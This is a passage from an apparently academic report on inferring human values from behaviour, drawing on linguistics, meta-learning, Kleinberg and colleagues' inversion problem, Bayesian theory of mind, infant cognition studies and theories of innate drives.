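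These objections matter little for forecasting choices but more for inferring values, which requires knowing which part of the process represents what the person wants. Centaur is trained to make correct predictions, and it can do so whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a participant's goals. It might have developed such a representation, but its accuracy is not enough to show that it has.

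### Grammar and the poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little informative speech to learn grammar by general methods. Suppose a child notices that "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" She could infer either of two rules: move the first "is" to the front, or move the main clause's "is" to the front. The rules give different results only in more complicated sentences. The first rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while the second turns it into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

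Children use the main-clause rule. Chomsky held that they do so even if they have hardly ever heard a sentence that rules out the alternative, so they must be born with a preference for rules about sentence structure. This is the *poverty-of-the-stimulus* argument. It has the same form as the argument that behaviour cannot determine values, because in both cases several hypotheses fit everything the learner has observed.

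*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments on this rule. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained neural networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and the networks learned the structural rule without being told that grammar depends on structure. The choice of objective mattered as much as the data.

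Large language models produce fluent, mostly grammatical text, much of it new. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early model, had a structure that no sentence in its training data shared. But these models typically learn from trillions of words, at least 10,000 times as many as a child, for whom estimates range from 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on amounts of text closer to a child's have much less impressive abilities.

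This evidence counts against the claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples. It does not show that a child could do so from what she hears without built-in knowledge or biases. Griffiths and colleagues take the large amount of data the models need as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases.

Prior expectations can also hinder a learner. Children expect shape to matter, which helps them only when shape defines the category. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image-recognition network. When one of six pairs of examples was labelled and the pairs were easy to compare, the children scored 100% on categories defined by shape, while the network scored 53%, close to guessing. On categories defined by size, the children scored 69% and the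 network 91%. When the pairs in the size categories were harder to compare, the children scored 48% even with all six pairs labelled, while the network scored 100%.

### Impossible languages

If a language model learned every pattern equally easily, its success with English would tell us little about how people learn. Researchers test whether models do this by using "impossible" languages, whose rules break patterns that linguists think all human languages share. For example, a rule might put "not" after the third word of every sentence, which is unlike human grammars because they do not seem to count words.

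In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained language models on English and on several impossible variants of it. Bowers and Mitchell read the results as showing that only two variants were harder to learn than English, and concluded that the models need no linguistic priors. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in the original study, replied that every variant was harder. They attributed this to biases that suit language but may be useful for much else. One is a preference for *information locality*, the tendency for parts of a sequence that help predict one another to be close together.

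Futrell and Mahowald also say that a good model of human learning need not fail on impossible languages. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

The 2026 exchange was also about what makes a bias specific to one domain. Rawski and Heinz pointed out that every learner can consider only certain hypotheses and that a network's biases depend on its architecture, which in their view makes those biases domain-specific. Futrell and Mahowald objected that this definition makes every learner domain-specific, so the term no longer distinguishes anything. They call a learner domain-general if its biases do not restrict it to one subject. They added that the success of such learners shows that the biases needed for language can be preferences rather than strict limits and need not be about language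 alone, but does not refute innate biases.

Their usage fits the distinction between general and content-specific priors. A preference for information locality favours real grammars even though it is not defined in terms of nouns or verbs, so an equally general preference might favour the correct division of behaviour into values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations of behaviour show that we cannot rely on a preference for short programs to do this, but they do not rule out every other general preference. Linguists can check a proposed bias against the sentences that speakers accept, but the right preference for dividing values from mistakes would be hard to recognise because there is no comparable list of people's mistakes.

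### Putting a prior into a general network

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and it usually starts from random ones. *Meta-learning* looks for better starting weights by practising on many related tasks. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, use a version with these steps:

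1. Start with weights θ and take one training step on a few examples from a task, which gives new weights θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ).
2. Measure the error of θ′ on other examples from the same task, L_test(θ′).
3. Repeat for many tasks, and change θ and α so as to reduce the average of these test errors.

In the formula, L_train is the error on the training examples, ∇L_train is the direction of weight change that would increase that error fastest, and α sets the step size.

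The starting weights that meta-learning gives a network are a prior, and they help only with tasks like those that produced them. Suppose a network has a single weight, and each training step moves it halfway to the right value for the task. If the right values in the practice tasks are all around 10, meta-learning will set the starting weight near 10. On a new task where the right value is 12, one step then moves the weight to 11, whereas a weight that started at 0 would only reach 6. But if the right value is −10, a weight that started at 10 only gets to 0, while one that started at 0 gets to −5.

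Meta-learned starting weights can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. Bencomo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues in which a network with such weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000.

Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 networks of four common types. In one task, a network saw five objects that did or did not fit a rule, such as "red and striped", and had to classify others. Average accuracy ranged from 64% to 73% with random starting weights and 200 training steps, depending on the type of network and how the objects were presented. It ranged from 82% to 86% with starting weights meta-learned from practice tasks and a single training step, so the starting weights mattered more than the network's design. But all four types failed badly when new tasks were very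 different from the practice tasks.

A network with a general-purpose design can still have detailed assumptions about one subject in its weights. For example, training Bourgin and colleagues' network on BEAST's predictions gave it a psychological theory that its architecture did not contain. This supports the view that a value learner could get its content-specific priors from data instead of from a programmer.

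A developer could meta-learn a prior for inferring values by treating each person as a task. But training requires correct answers to compare with the network's output. If the answers are people's choices, the network will learn to predict choices from few examples. To train it to infer values, someone must already know what many people value. Schwarzer and colleagues had this information only for simulated people.

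### Errors that the data never correct

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that much of the recent progress in AI came from finding ways to get an error-correcting signal from data. A language model predicts the next word in a text, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual word. A network that predicts how people choose between gambles learns in the same way from their actual choices. But no data set records whether a choice expressed a value or was a mistake.

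One of the two sets of values that Peterson and colleagues' mixture model learned shows loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Suppose Nadia always gives losses twice the weight of gains when she chooses. She turns down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 because, with the loss doubled, the bet comes to ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25.

Losing money may really be twice as bad for her as winning the same amount is good, in which case a machine that manages her savings should refuse such bets. Or losses may matter to her no more than gains, but she flinches when she has to choose. The bet is then worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = 25 to her, and the machine should take it. Both explanations give the same probability for every choice she makes between gambles, so however many choices the machine observes, only its prior can favour one explanation over the other. In the earlier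 calculation, by contrast, the choices of 990 people outweighed a bad theory because they differed from its prediction.

The forum post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* suggests a stricter test, judging an inferred hidden quantity by whether it supports good predictions in many different situations. This would expose some errors, such as a reward function for Nadia that leaves out her lunches. But the two accounts of her caution predict the same choices in every situation. The accounts might predict different feelings after an actual loss, but to use those feelings, the learner would have to assume that they reveal her values better than her choices do.

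Two accounts of Nadia that predict the same choices can still lead a machine to do opposite things with her money. Grammar doesn't have this problem, because if two sets of rules accept exactly the same sentences, a speaker who uses either will be understood. The difference matters only to linguists.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe how this difficulty affects ordinary software. They define an inversion problem as one where the goal depends on a mental state that behavioural data do not measure directly. Their example is a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders larger bags, so the owner eats more of them than he wants to. The pantry predicts what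 he will eat very well, and more data would make its predictions better.

They compare the task to sonar. A submarine sends out a sound, times the echo, and calculates

distance = speed of sound × time / 2

If a sonar echo takes 2 seconds to return and the crew assume that sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, they will place the object 1,500 metres away. If the real speed is 1,450 metres per second, the object is 1,450 metres away. A million more pings would measure the time more precisely but would not reduce the 50-metre error. To correct it, the crew need to know how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound. Similarly, to infer values from behaviour, a learner needs to know how mental states produce behaviour.

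A better predictor of human behaviour can be worse at the real task. Kleinberg and colleagues note that developers usually train X-ray-reading programs on radiologists' diagnoses, and cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. Suppose their error rate rises from 4% to 5%. A program that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would misdiagnose 5% of the patients seen at the end of a shift. A program that diagnosed all of those patients correctly would score lower as a predictor, because it would disagree with the radiologists in 5% of cases.

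In medicine, a later test or the course of the disease can sometimes show whether a diagnosis was right. For preferences, the closest thing to an independent check is asking people. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in which the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion below posts by friends of the user's own, even after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the content. When asked, users valued posts by both groups about equally. The feature that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions that users would not endorse.

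Kleinberg and colleagues propose to correct for this bias by combining quick behaviour, such as clicks, with slower behaviour, such as comments, and with surveys of a small sample of users. But even slow behaviour is partly automatic, so the learner has to extrapolate to fully deliberate choices. Suppose the bias is 30% for clicks and 20% for comments. For fully deliberate choices it might be 10%, if it keeps falling at the same rate, or 18%, if it levels off. The data don't show which is right, and they conclude that designers need a mathematical model from psychology.

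An imperfect correction for bias in people's behaviour can still be useful. People click on the top search results more often partly because they are at the top. Researchers measured this effect in eye-tracking studies, and search engines that allow for it rank results better, although their estimates of what a user wants are still far from complete.

These corrections depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' definition of preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They also say that we can never hope to measure true preferences. This definition is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is plausible when someone is choosing whether to eat Doritos, but less so when someone deliberates, decides against every holiday, and later wishes she had gone.

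Some of the same researchers address a further difficulty in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025). People make mistakes, but they also want different things, so a correction that helps one person may override another's real preference. The researchers suggest that algorithms could act as thought partners, helping each person reach a considered view of her own. A learner could then use her judgement of her past choices as a label, provided the conversation helped her find out what she wanted rather than persuading her to want it.

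## How people read goals from behaviour

People routinely infer each other's goals from behaviour, although Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity alone is not enough to do this. If a friend sees Nadia pat her pockets at the front door and turn back, he concludes that she wants her keys and forgot them, and most onlookers would agree. He has no list of her rewards, so he must be relying on priors of some kind. Psychologists have tried to find out what these priors are and how early they appear.

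### Running a planner backwards

The most developed account is *Bayesian theory of mind*, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set out from 2009 onwards. Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and goals. On this account, an observer has a rough model of how people plan, in which someone with a given goal and given beliefs tends to choose actions that reach the goal cheaply. The observer then uses the model in reverse:

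P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs)

Suppose a man turns into a street that leads to a pharmacy and a bakery. People going to the pharmacy take this street 80% of the time, and people going to the bakery, who have another good route, take it 40% of the time. If the observer thought both goals equally likely beforehand, the probability that he is going to the pharmacy is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.67. If she thought that only one walker in ten wants the pharmacy, it is

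(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

The same action therefore points to different goals depending on the prior. More evidence can correct a bad prior of this kind. Four independent clues as strong as this one would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.64. But no number of clues could rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which he wants the opposite and always heads the wrong way. Bayesian theory of mind excludes that account from the start, because its model of planning assumes that people tend to move towards their goals.

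An observer who also considers a person's beliefs can infer desires that the person never satisfies. In one of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's experiments, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, which wasn't there. The model produces the same inference, because he would otherwise have had little reason to make the detour.

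*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use such inferences to guide their own actions. Players searched a maze for a treasure chest, and some chests lay behind a barrier that only an amulet could open. Players could search for the amulet themselves or, for a smaller penalty, watch another character who knew which wizard had it. A model that inferred the character's goal and weighed the penalty for watching predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83 across the game's levels. On one map, people watched for 2.86 steps on average, and the model predicted about 3. When the researchers added two more wizards, both figures rose to about 7.

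The players knew from the start that the character wanted one of three chests. The experiment is good evidence that adults can infer a goal from actions when someone gives them a short list of possible goals, but outside the laboratory they have to supply the list themselves.

People sometimes commit to a bad plan, and a planner whose only fault is random noise is a poor model of this. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) therefore simulates a person who searches ahead for a limited and partly random number of steps, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. In one example, a character who wants a blue gem uses its first key on a nearby door, although it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. The program still infers that the character wanted the blue gem. Toddlers seem capable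 of something similar, since 18-month-olds offer to help adults whose plans have failed.

The learner here can separate a goal from a mistake because its designers decided that the goals are gems and that mistakes come from too little planning. The program has no way to represent a character that gets stuck because it likes the room it is in.

### Costs as evidence of value

The *naive utility calculus*, which Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues described in 2016, is a simpler version of the same idea. According to this account, even young children assume that people choose whatever gives them the highest utility:

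U = R(goal) − C(action)

Here R is how much the person wants the goal, and C is how much they must give up to reach it. Someone who accepts that sacrifice must want the goal at least that much, and someone who refuses must want it less.

*Dangerous Ground*, a study of infants aged 12 to 15 months, extends this research from effort to danger. The researchers varied the danger by changing how far a character could fall. The study reports that infants expected characters to avoid danger where they could, and inferred how much a character valued a goal from the danger it accepted to reach it. No character fell in the films, so the infants had not learned about the danger from seeing an accident there.

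Suppose a character counts the danger of jumping a trench as a loss of 1 for each metre of depth. It jumps a trench three metres deep to reach a red ball. It refuses to jump the same trench for a blue ball, but jumps one that is a metre deep. The red ball must then be worth at least 3 to the character, and the blue ball between 1 and 3. An observer can tell that the character prefers red without seeing it choose between the two.

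The calculation requires the observer to know how much the character dislikes danger. If it enjoyed jumping deep trenches, its jumps would be much weaker evidence of how much it wanted the balls. So the naive utility calculus combines a prior about minds, that people weigh what they want against what they want to avoid, with a modest prior about values, that they want to avoid effort and danger. The prior about values is usually right, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

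Adults also have more detailed priors about what other people value, and some of them are wrong. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people play games in which one player chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger, and another player predicted her choice. Most choosers cared somewhat about the stranger's payoff but gave their own about nine times as much weight. They also disliked being ahead of the stranger more than being behind. The predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but wrongly expected choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead.

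Suppose Nadia can take 5 and leave the stranger 1, or give them both 4. Suppose also that she cares only about her own payoff and about being ahead, and that each unit by which she is ahead lowers a split's value to her by 0.3. The unequal split is then worth 5 − 4 × 0.3 = 3.8 to her and the equal one is worth 4, so she will probably choose the equal one. A predictor who assumes a reduction of 0.1 per unit will value the unequal split at 4.6 and expect her to take the 5. If she chooses the equal split, he will find out that he was wrong. In the games, a model with Bayesian updating after each choice described people's predictions better than the alternatives without it.

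### What infants expect of other agents

Infants can't report what they think someone wants, so researchers measure how long they look at events. The researchers show an infant the same kind of event repeatedly and then change it in one of two ways. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

Amanda Woodward used this method in 1998 with infants of five and nine months. They watched a hand reach several times for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. The reach to the left was the more familiar movement, so their surprise suggests they expected the hand to reach for the same toy rather than to the same place.

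In a 1995 study by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the small circle repeated the now unnecessary jump than when it took a straight path they had not seen before. If the circle had moved inefficiently from the start, infants formed no expectation either way. Gergely and Csibra later described this as a naive theory of rational action, in which infants relate what an agent does to its goal and its surroundings.

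*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) reviews further findings of this kind. Infants of 9 and 13 months expected a person to keep reaching for the toy she had preferred, but had no such expectation about a different person. At 12 months, infants understood someone pulling a cloth as trying to get the toy on it. At 16 months, they expected a person facing two identical objects to take the one in an open container rather than the one under a lid.

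The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke attributes these abilities to *core knowledge*, a few limited, abstract systems of knowledge that she argues evolution has given infants, including systems for objects, places and agents. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) summarises her view of the system for agents as a unified set of concepts: agents cause things to happen, pursue goals, act efficiently and depend on what they can perceive. The system does not specify which goals people in a particular family or culture will have. In this report's terms, core knowledge would be an innate prior about minds that contains very little information about values.

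Other psychologists accept most of the findings but disagree about what explains them. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues think infants understand mental states, while Woodward thinks infants' separate abilities come from their own experience of acting.

### Infants and networks on the same tests

Most infant experiments used different displays and tested one expectation at a time, so they are hard to compare with one another or with computer programs. Gandhi and colleagues built their benchmark to allow both comparisons. It uses short animated films, seen from above, of simple shapes without eyes or limbs moving around a grid. Each test starts with eight films that show how a shape behaves and ends with either an expected or an unexpected film. A program passes if it rates the unexpected film as less plausible.

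Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark over video calls. The first experiment had 26 infants and two tasks, and the second had 58 infants and six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants on each task. In both experiments, infants looked longer when a shape went to a new object in the old place, and when a shape that had moved efficiently took a needless detour. The result for objects was only just significant each time, with p = 0.040 in the first experiment and 0.049 in the second.

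Two of the other tasks produced no clear result. Infants did not look longer when the original shape changed its preference than when a new shape chose differently, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. They also looked about equally long at a shape that abandoned its favourite object whether or not walls blocked access to the object. Across all six tasks, they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected films. Earlier studies found these expectations, but with live actors or older children, so the plain displays may have been too hard for infants of 11 months.

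The neural networks in the study failed to capture what the infants knew. A Bayesian model had almost completely solved the benchmark the year before. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies for that model and for three networks that Gandhi and colleagues had tested. The table combines these accuracies with the infants' results. Guessing would score 50%.

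| Expectation | 11-month-olds | Best of three networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue objects, not places | Yes | 48.3% | 99.7% |
| Agents act efficiently, unless they have shown otherwise | Yes, for agents that had been efficient | 88.8% | 96.0% |
| A preference belongs to one agent | No clear result | 50.3% | 99.2% |
| Agents settle for another object if they cannot reach their favourite | No clear result | 81.6% | 99.7% |

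One of the networks scored only 26.3% on the first task, so it usually rated the wrong film as more plausible. A program would do this if it had learned to predict that the shape would be in its usual place. The networks predicted efficient paths well, but their scores fell to between 50% and 74% on tests with a shape that had moved inefficiently from the start. The Bayesian model scored 96.6% on those tests.

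The designers of the Bayesian model built in most of the theory that psychologists attribute to infants:

- Each agent has stable preferences among the objects, and its goal is always to reach one of them.
- It plans with a correct map of the grid, on which every move has a cost, and it knows which objects it can't reach.
- It chooses its moves by the Boltzmann rule, with its own β as a measure of its efficiency.

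The model still has to learn which object each agent prefers and how efficient the agent is, which takes only a few films. Suppose the model starts as if a shape had already chosen each of two objects once. After the shape has gone to the blue object eight times, the probability that it will do so again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 90%. If it goes to the red object instead, the model's estimate of its goal shifts by 90 percentage points, which counts as a large surprise. A new shape starts at 50%, so the same choice is less surprising. If walls surround the blue object, the model rules it out and predicts that the shape will choose red.

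The model also starts with a probability distribution over β that allows only positive values. This rules out the reversed account, in which a shape is trying to avoid the object it keeps approaching, before the model processes any films. The model can still infer that a shape is clumsy.

The model's success shows that these assumptions are enough for the benchmark, but not that infants use them. On two tasks, the model almost always gave answers that the 11-month-olds showed no sign of giving. Its task was also easier than an infant's because it received every object's position directly, although a version that worked out positions from three-dimensional scenes did about as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that designing such models takes more effort as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

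The failure of the early networks does not show that a general learner must fail. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) found that a newer type of network matched the infants more closely, but its errors showed that it was prone to exploiting quirks of the training data. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) compared people with large models that process both images and text, and found that the models still had trouble with a task that required predicting how living and lifeless things would behave. This finding applies to the models of that year, and such results become outdated quickly.

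### Helpers and hinderers

The evidence so far is about how infants expect agents to pursue goals. Researchers have separately studied whether infants approve of some goals more than others, which would involve values.

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that infants prefer a character that helps another to one that hinders it. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. A second shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

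Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results, so Hamlin and many other researchers ran a large joint replication, ManyBabies4. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Only 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a control condition, where the shapes pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

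In the original study, 26 of 28 infants chose the helper. The replication would almost certainly have detected an effect that large. The replication's researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than people had thought, appears later or does not exist. They used videos, while the original was a live puppet show, so infants might still respond to live helpers. Some of the younger infants may also not have understood that the shape was trying to climb, in which case they could not have recognised the helper as helpful.

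The evidence that infants read goals is currently much stronger than the evidence that they favour helpful goals. Infants may have some innate drives, but this experiment gives little reason to think they have a built-in prior that helping is good.

### Where the shared assumptions come from

Armstrong and Mindermann infer from people's agreement about wants and mistakes that people share priors, beyond simplicity, "that are not learned from observations". The theorem supports part of this inference by showing that people's judgements must draw on more than observed behaviour and general priors. But a growing child is not limited to these, so the additional assumptions could come from several sources, some involving a good deal of learning.

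Infants may rely on innate structure to read goals. Newborns prefer to look at faces, eyes and the movements of living things, and within a couple of days of birth they also prefer shapes that start moving by themselves, according to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people come to see simple shapes as alive. The benchmark also suggests that any innate structure is abstract, since 11-month-olds attributed goals to eyeless shapes seen from above, which look nothing like the people they know. But those infants had had 11 months to watch people, and Woodward's youngest had had five, so both groups could have learned to read goals from experience. The newborns' preference for looking at moving shapes also doesn't show that they have a theory of how agents choose.

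A small innate bias might be enough to get learning started. Treger and Ullman trained two networks to predict where a figure would go next. Living figures followed an object they had approached before, while lifeless ones repeated their earlier movement. One network also received a label marking each figure as living or lifeless. With 320 training examples, the network with the label predicted perfectly, while the one without it reached about 80%. Four times as much data raised the second network's accuracy only to 87%. On entirely new figures, the network with the label scored 100% and the other scored 65%.

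The network learned from the examples how living things behave, since the label did not contain that information. In a baby, an inborn attraction to self-propelled movement could serve as the label. The baby would then learn much of her psychology from observation, but only because the inborn attraction had sorted the examples for her.

Infants also have evidence that no outside observer has, because they act themselves. In a 2005 experiment, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards, these infants noticed when someone else changed the goal of their reach, but infants without the practice did not. An infant who reaches for a toy can feel whether getting it satisfies her, so she has examples in which she knows both the behaviour and something about the want behind it. Schwarzer and colleagues had to take such examples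 from a simulator.

Infants may not need this kind of experience for every expectation. Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke reported in 2019 that three-month-olds who could not yet reach for objects already expected other people's reaches to be efficient, provided the reach visibly affected the object. The two findings are compatible if infants begin with a sense of efficiency and refine their understanding of particular actions through practice.

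Once children understand speech, adults tell them a lot about wants and mistakes. A child hears "oops", "she didn't mean to" and "he only wants attention", and can learn to predict when people will say such things. If she says a drink was spilled on purpose and her father corrects her, his correction gives her an error signal that a record of behaviour alone lacks. She could learn in this way to agree with everyone around her without having been born with their standards.

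Such learning would explain why the standards vary. Joan Miller found developmental differences as well as the differences between Americans and Indians that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, and she connected both to how each culture thinks about persons. This variation fits badly with a set of unlearned assumptions. Even if people's verdicts contain information that is not in the behaviour they judge, children could have learned it from hearing those verdicts.

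Teaching does not refute the theorem, because words are also behaviour. A learner could learn when people say "mistake" without treating the word as evidence of what they want. To accept people's verdicts as a guide to their values, it needs a further assumption about whose word to take. That single assumption is much smaller than a complete theory of human error, and a defender of general-purpose learning could reasonably ask to build in only that.

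People can also use their own minds as models of other people's. Nadia's friend can imagine patting his own pockets at the door and notice what he would be looking for. He doesn't need a theory of how people plan, because he can apply his own planner to her situation. In Bayesian terms, his prior for her rewards and planner is centred on his own. This works because people's bodies, brains and needs are much alike.

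The method leads people to attribute their own tastes to others unless they correct for it. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult showed that she liked broccoli and disliked crackers, and then asked a child for some food. Children of 14 months mostly gave her crackers, which they preferred themselves. Children of 18 months gave her the broccoli, so they could set aside their own preference when her behaviour showed a different one.

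Mistakes are harder to correct for than tastes, because an observer who shares a bias may not see it as one. If high numbers also make Nadia's friend willing to pay more for chocolate, her purchase will look sensible to him when he imagines himself in her place. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and that people persistently fail to notice their own. Agreement between human observers may therefore reflect shared errors as well as knowledge.

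A machine built differently from people cannot use this method. If a chess program inferred human players' goals from what would lead the program itself to play the same moves, it would infer that a beginner who loses her queen was trying to lose it. To avoid this mistake, the program would have to represent human short-sightedness separately from its own way of choosing moves. It could instead run an imitation of a human mind, such as a network trained on people's choices. But the imitation would model what people do without the sense of having wanted something, which a person has when she imagines herself in another's place.

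## Where human values get their content

A machine that serves people only has to work out what they value, without acquiring those values itself. A chef who has lost her sense of smell is in the same position. She can still learn which dishes her customers like by watching what they order and what they leave on the plate. A child, by contrast, has to acquire the value, and one born without hunger or any pleasure in eating would probably never come to care about food.

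Evidence that children need innate drives to acquire values does not show that a machine needs the same drives to infer them. But if everyone starts from the same few drives, a learner that knows those drives has fewer possible values to consider. That knowledge would be a content-specific prior, and how much it helps depends on how much of what people value is innate.

### Emotions shared with other mammals

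Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divide human values into values that people share with other mammals, the effects of human cognition, and the products of several thousand years of social and cultural history. They propose that a value learner start with a rough model of the mammalian values and refine it by watching people.

For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Panksepp and Biven link these to brain regions that lie mostly beneath the cortex. Panic or grief, for example, is the distress a young animal feels when it loses its mother, and it drives animals to seek company. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that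 expected people to feel care and grief would be less likely to make this mistake.

A good prior also speeds up learning. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, point out that a machine that learns from fewer examples has fewer chances to do harm while it learns. Suppose 1,024 explanations of a family's behaviour are equally likely and each observation rules out half of those that remain. The machine needs ten observations to find the right one. If knowing about mammalian emotions leaves only eight explanations, the machine needs three observations.

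A prior about emotions could also rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account of a person, in which she always acts against her wishes. Observation alone cannot rule it out. According to Panksepp and Biven, animals would rather not be afraid. A learner with this prior can reject the account in which Nadia loves being afraid and keeps running from danger by mistake. If it also assumes that she chooses in much the same way in the rest of her life, it can reject the reversed account of her dinner choices.

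The list is less useful for identifying ordinary mistakes. If a man shouts at his son, knowing about rage helps explain why, but it doesn't settle whether a machine should help him win the argument or calm down. The list also doesn't specify most of the details of what people want. Sarma and Hay expect some of these details to hide agreement. For example, when two friends argue over whether to eat Indian or Italian food, one may want spice and the other noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit both.

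Scientists also disagree about whether the list is right. Some trace emotions to programs that evolution has conserved across species, while others think people construct emotions mostly through social inference. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds the second view. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) reports that she doubts the methods and interpretation of much of the research on animal emotions, and recommends replicating the key findings before relying on them to design AI systems.

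### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a more detailed theory of how innate drives lead to adult values. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts out mostly random and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits. It produces innate reactions, as well as the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

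The chess program AlphaZero has a similar division. Its reward function contains only the result of the game, and the program learns all its strategy from that. The human equivalent would be far more complicated, but still much simpler than the values it helps to produce. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Genes affect what people find beautiful, but nobody has a gene for liking a particular river. Someone may like a river more because she had her first kiss beside it.

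Recent maps of the mouse brain give this division some support. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of these maps, the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep structures have the most types of neuron. Larger learning regions contain many more neurons but hardly any more types, while in the steering regions the number of types rises quickly with the number of neurons. According to the review, this is because learning requires many copies of a general-purpose circuit, while each innate drive or reflex requires its own circuit.

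Experiments also link some of these cells to particular drives. In rodents, stimulating different groups of them can produce thirst, itching, nausea or an experience like loneliness. People have felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their hypothalamus or midbrain.

The cell maps are good evidence that genes specify a lot of detail in the deep structures, but much of that detail may have little to do with values. One of the review's examples is swallowing, which requires precise timing of dozens of muscles. The review is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Byrnes inspired its idea of the two subsystems and helped with the writing, so its interpretation is not independent support for his theory.

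### How genes could affect learned concepts

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that if the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, then in most cases genes cannot directly make people care about them. Genes can attach a reaction to signals from the eyes or the skin, because those signals arrive in predictable places. But a person has to learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one brain to another. Turner infers that genes cannot specify a circuit that makes people afraid whenever they think about death. Programmers have the same difficulty if they want a neural network to value trees, since they don't know in advance which part of the network will represent a tree.

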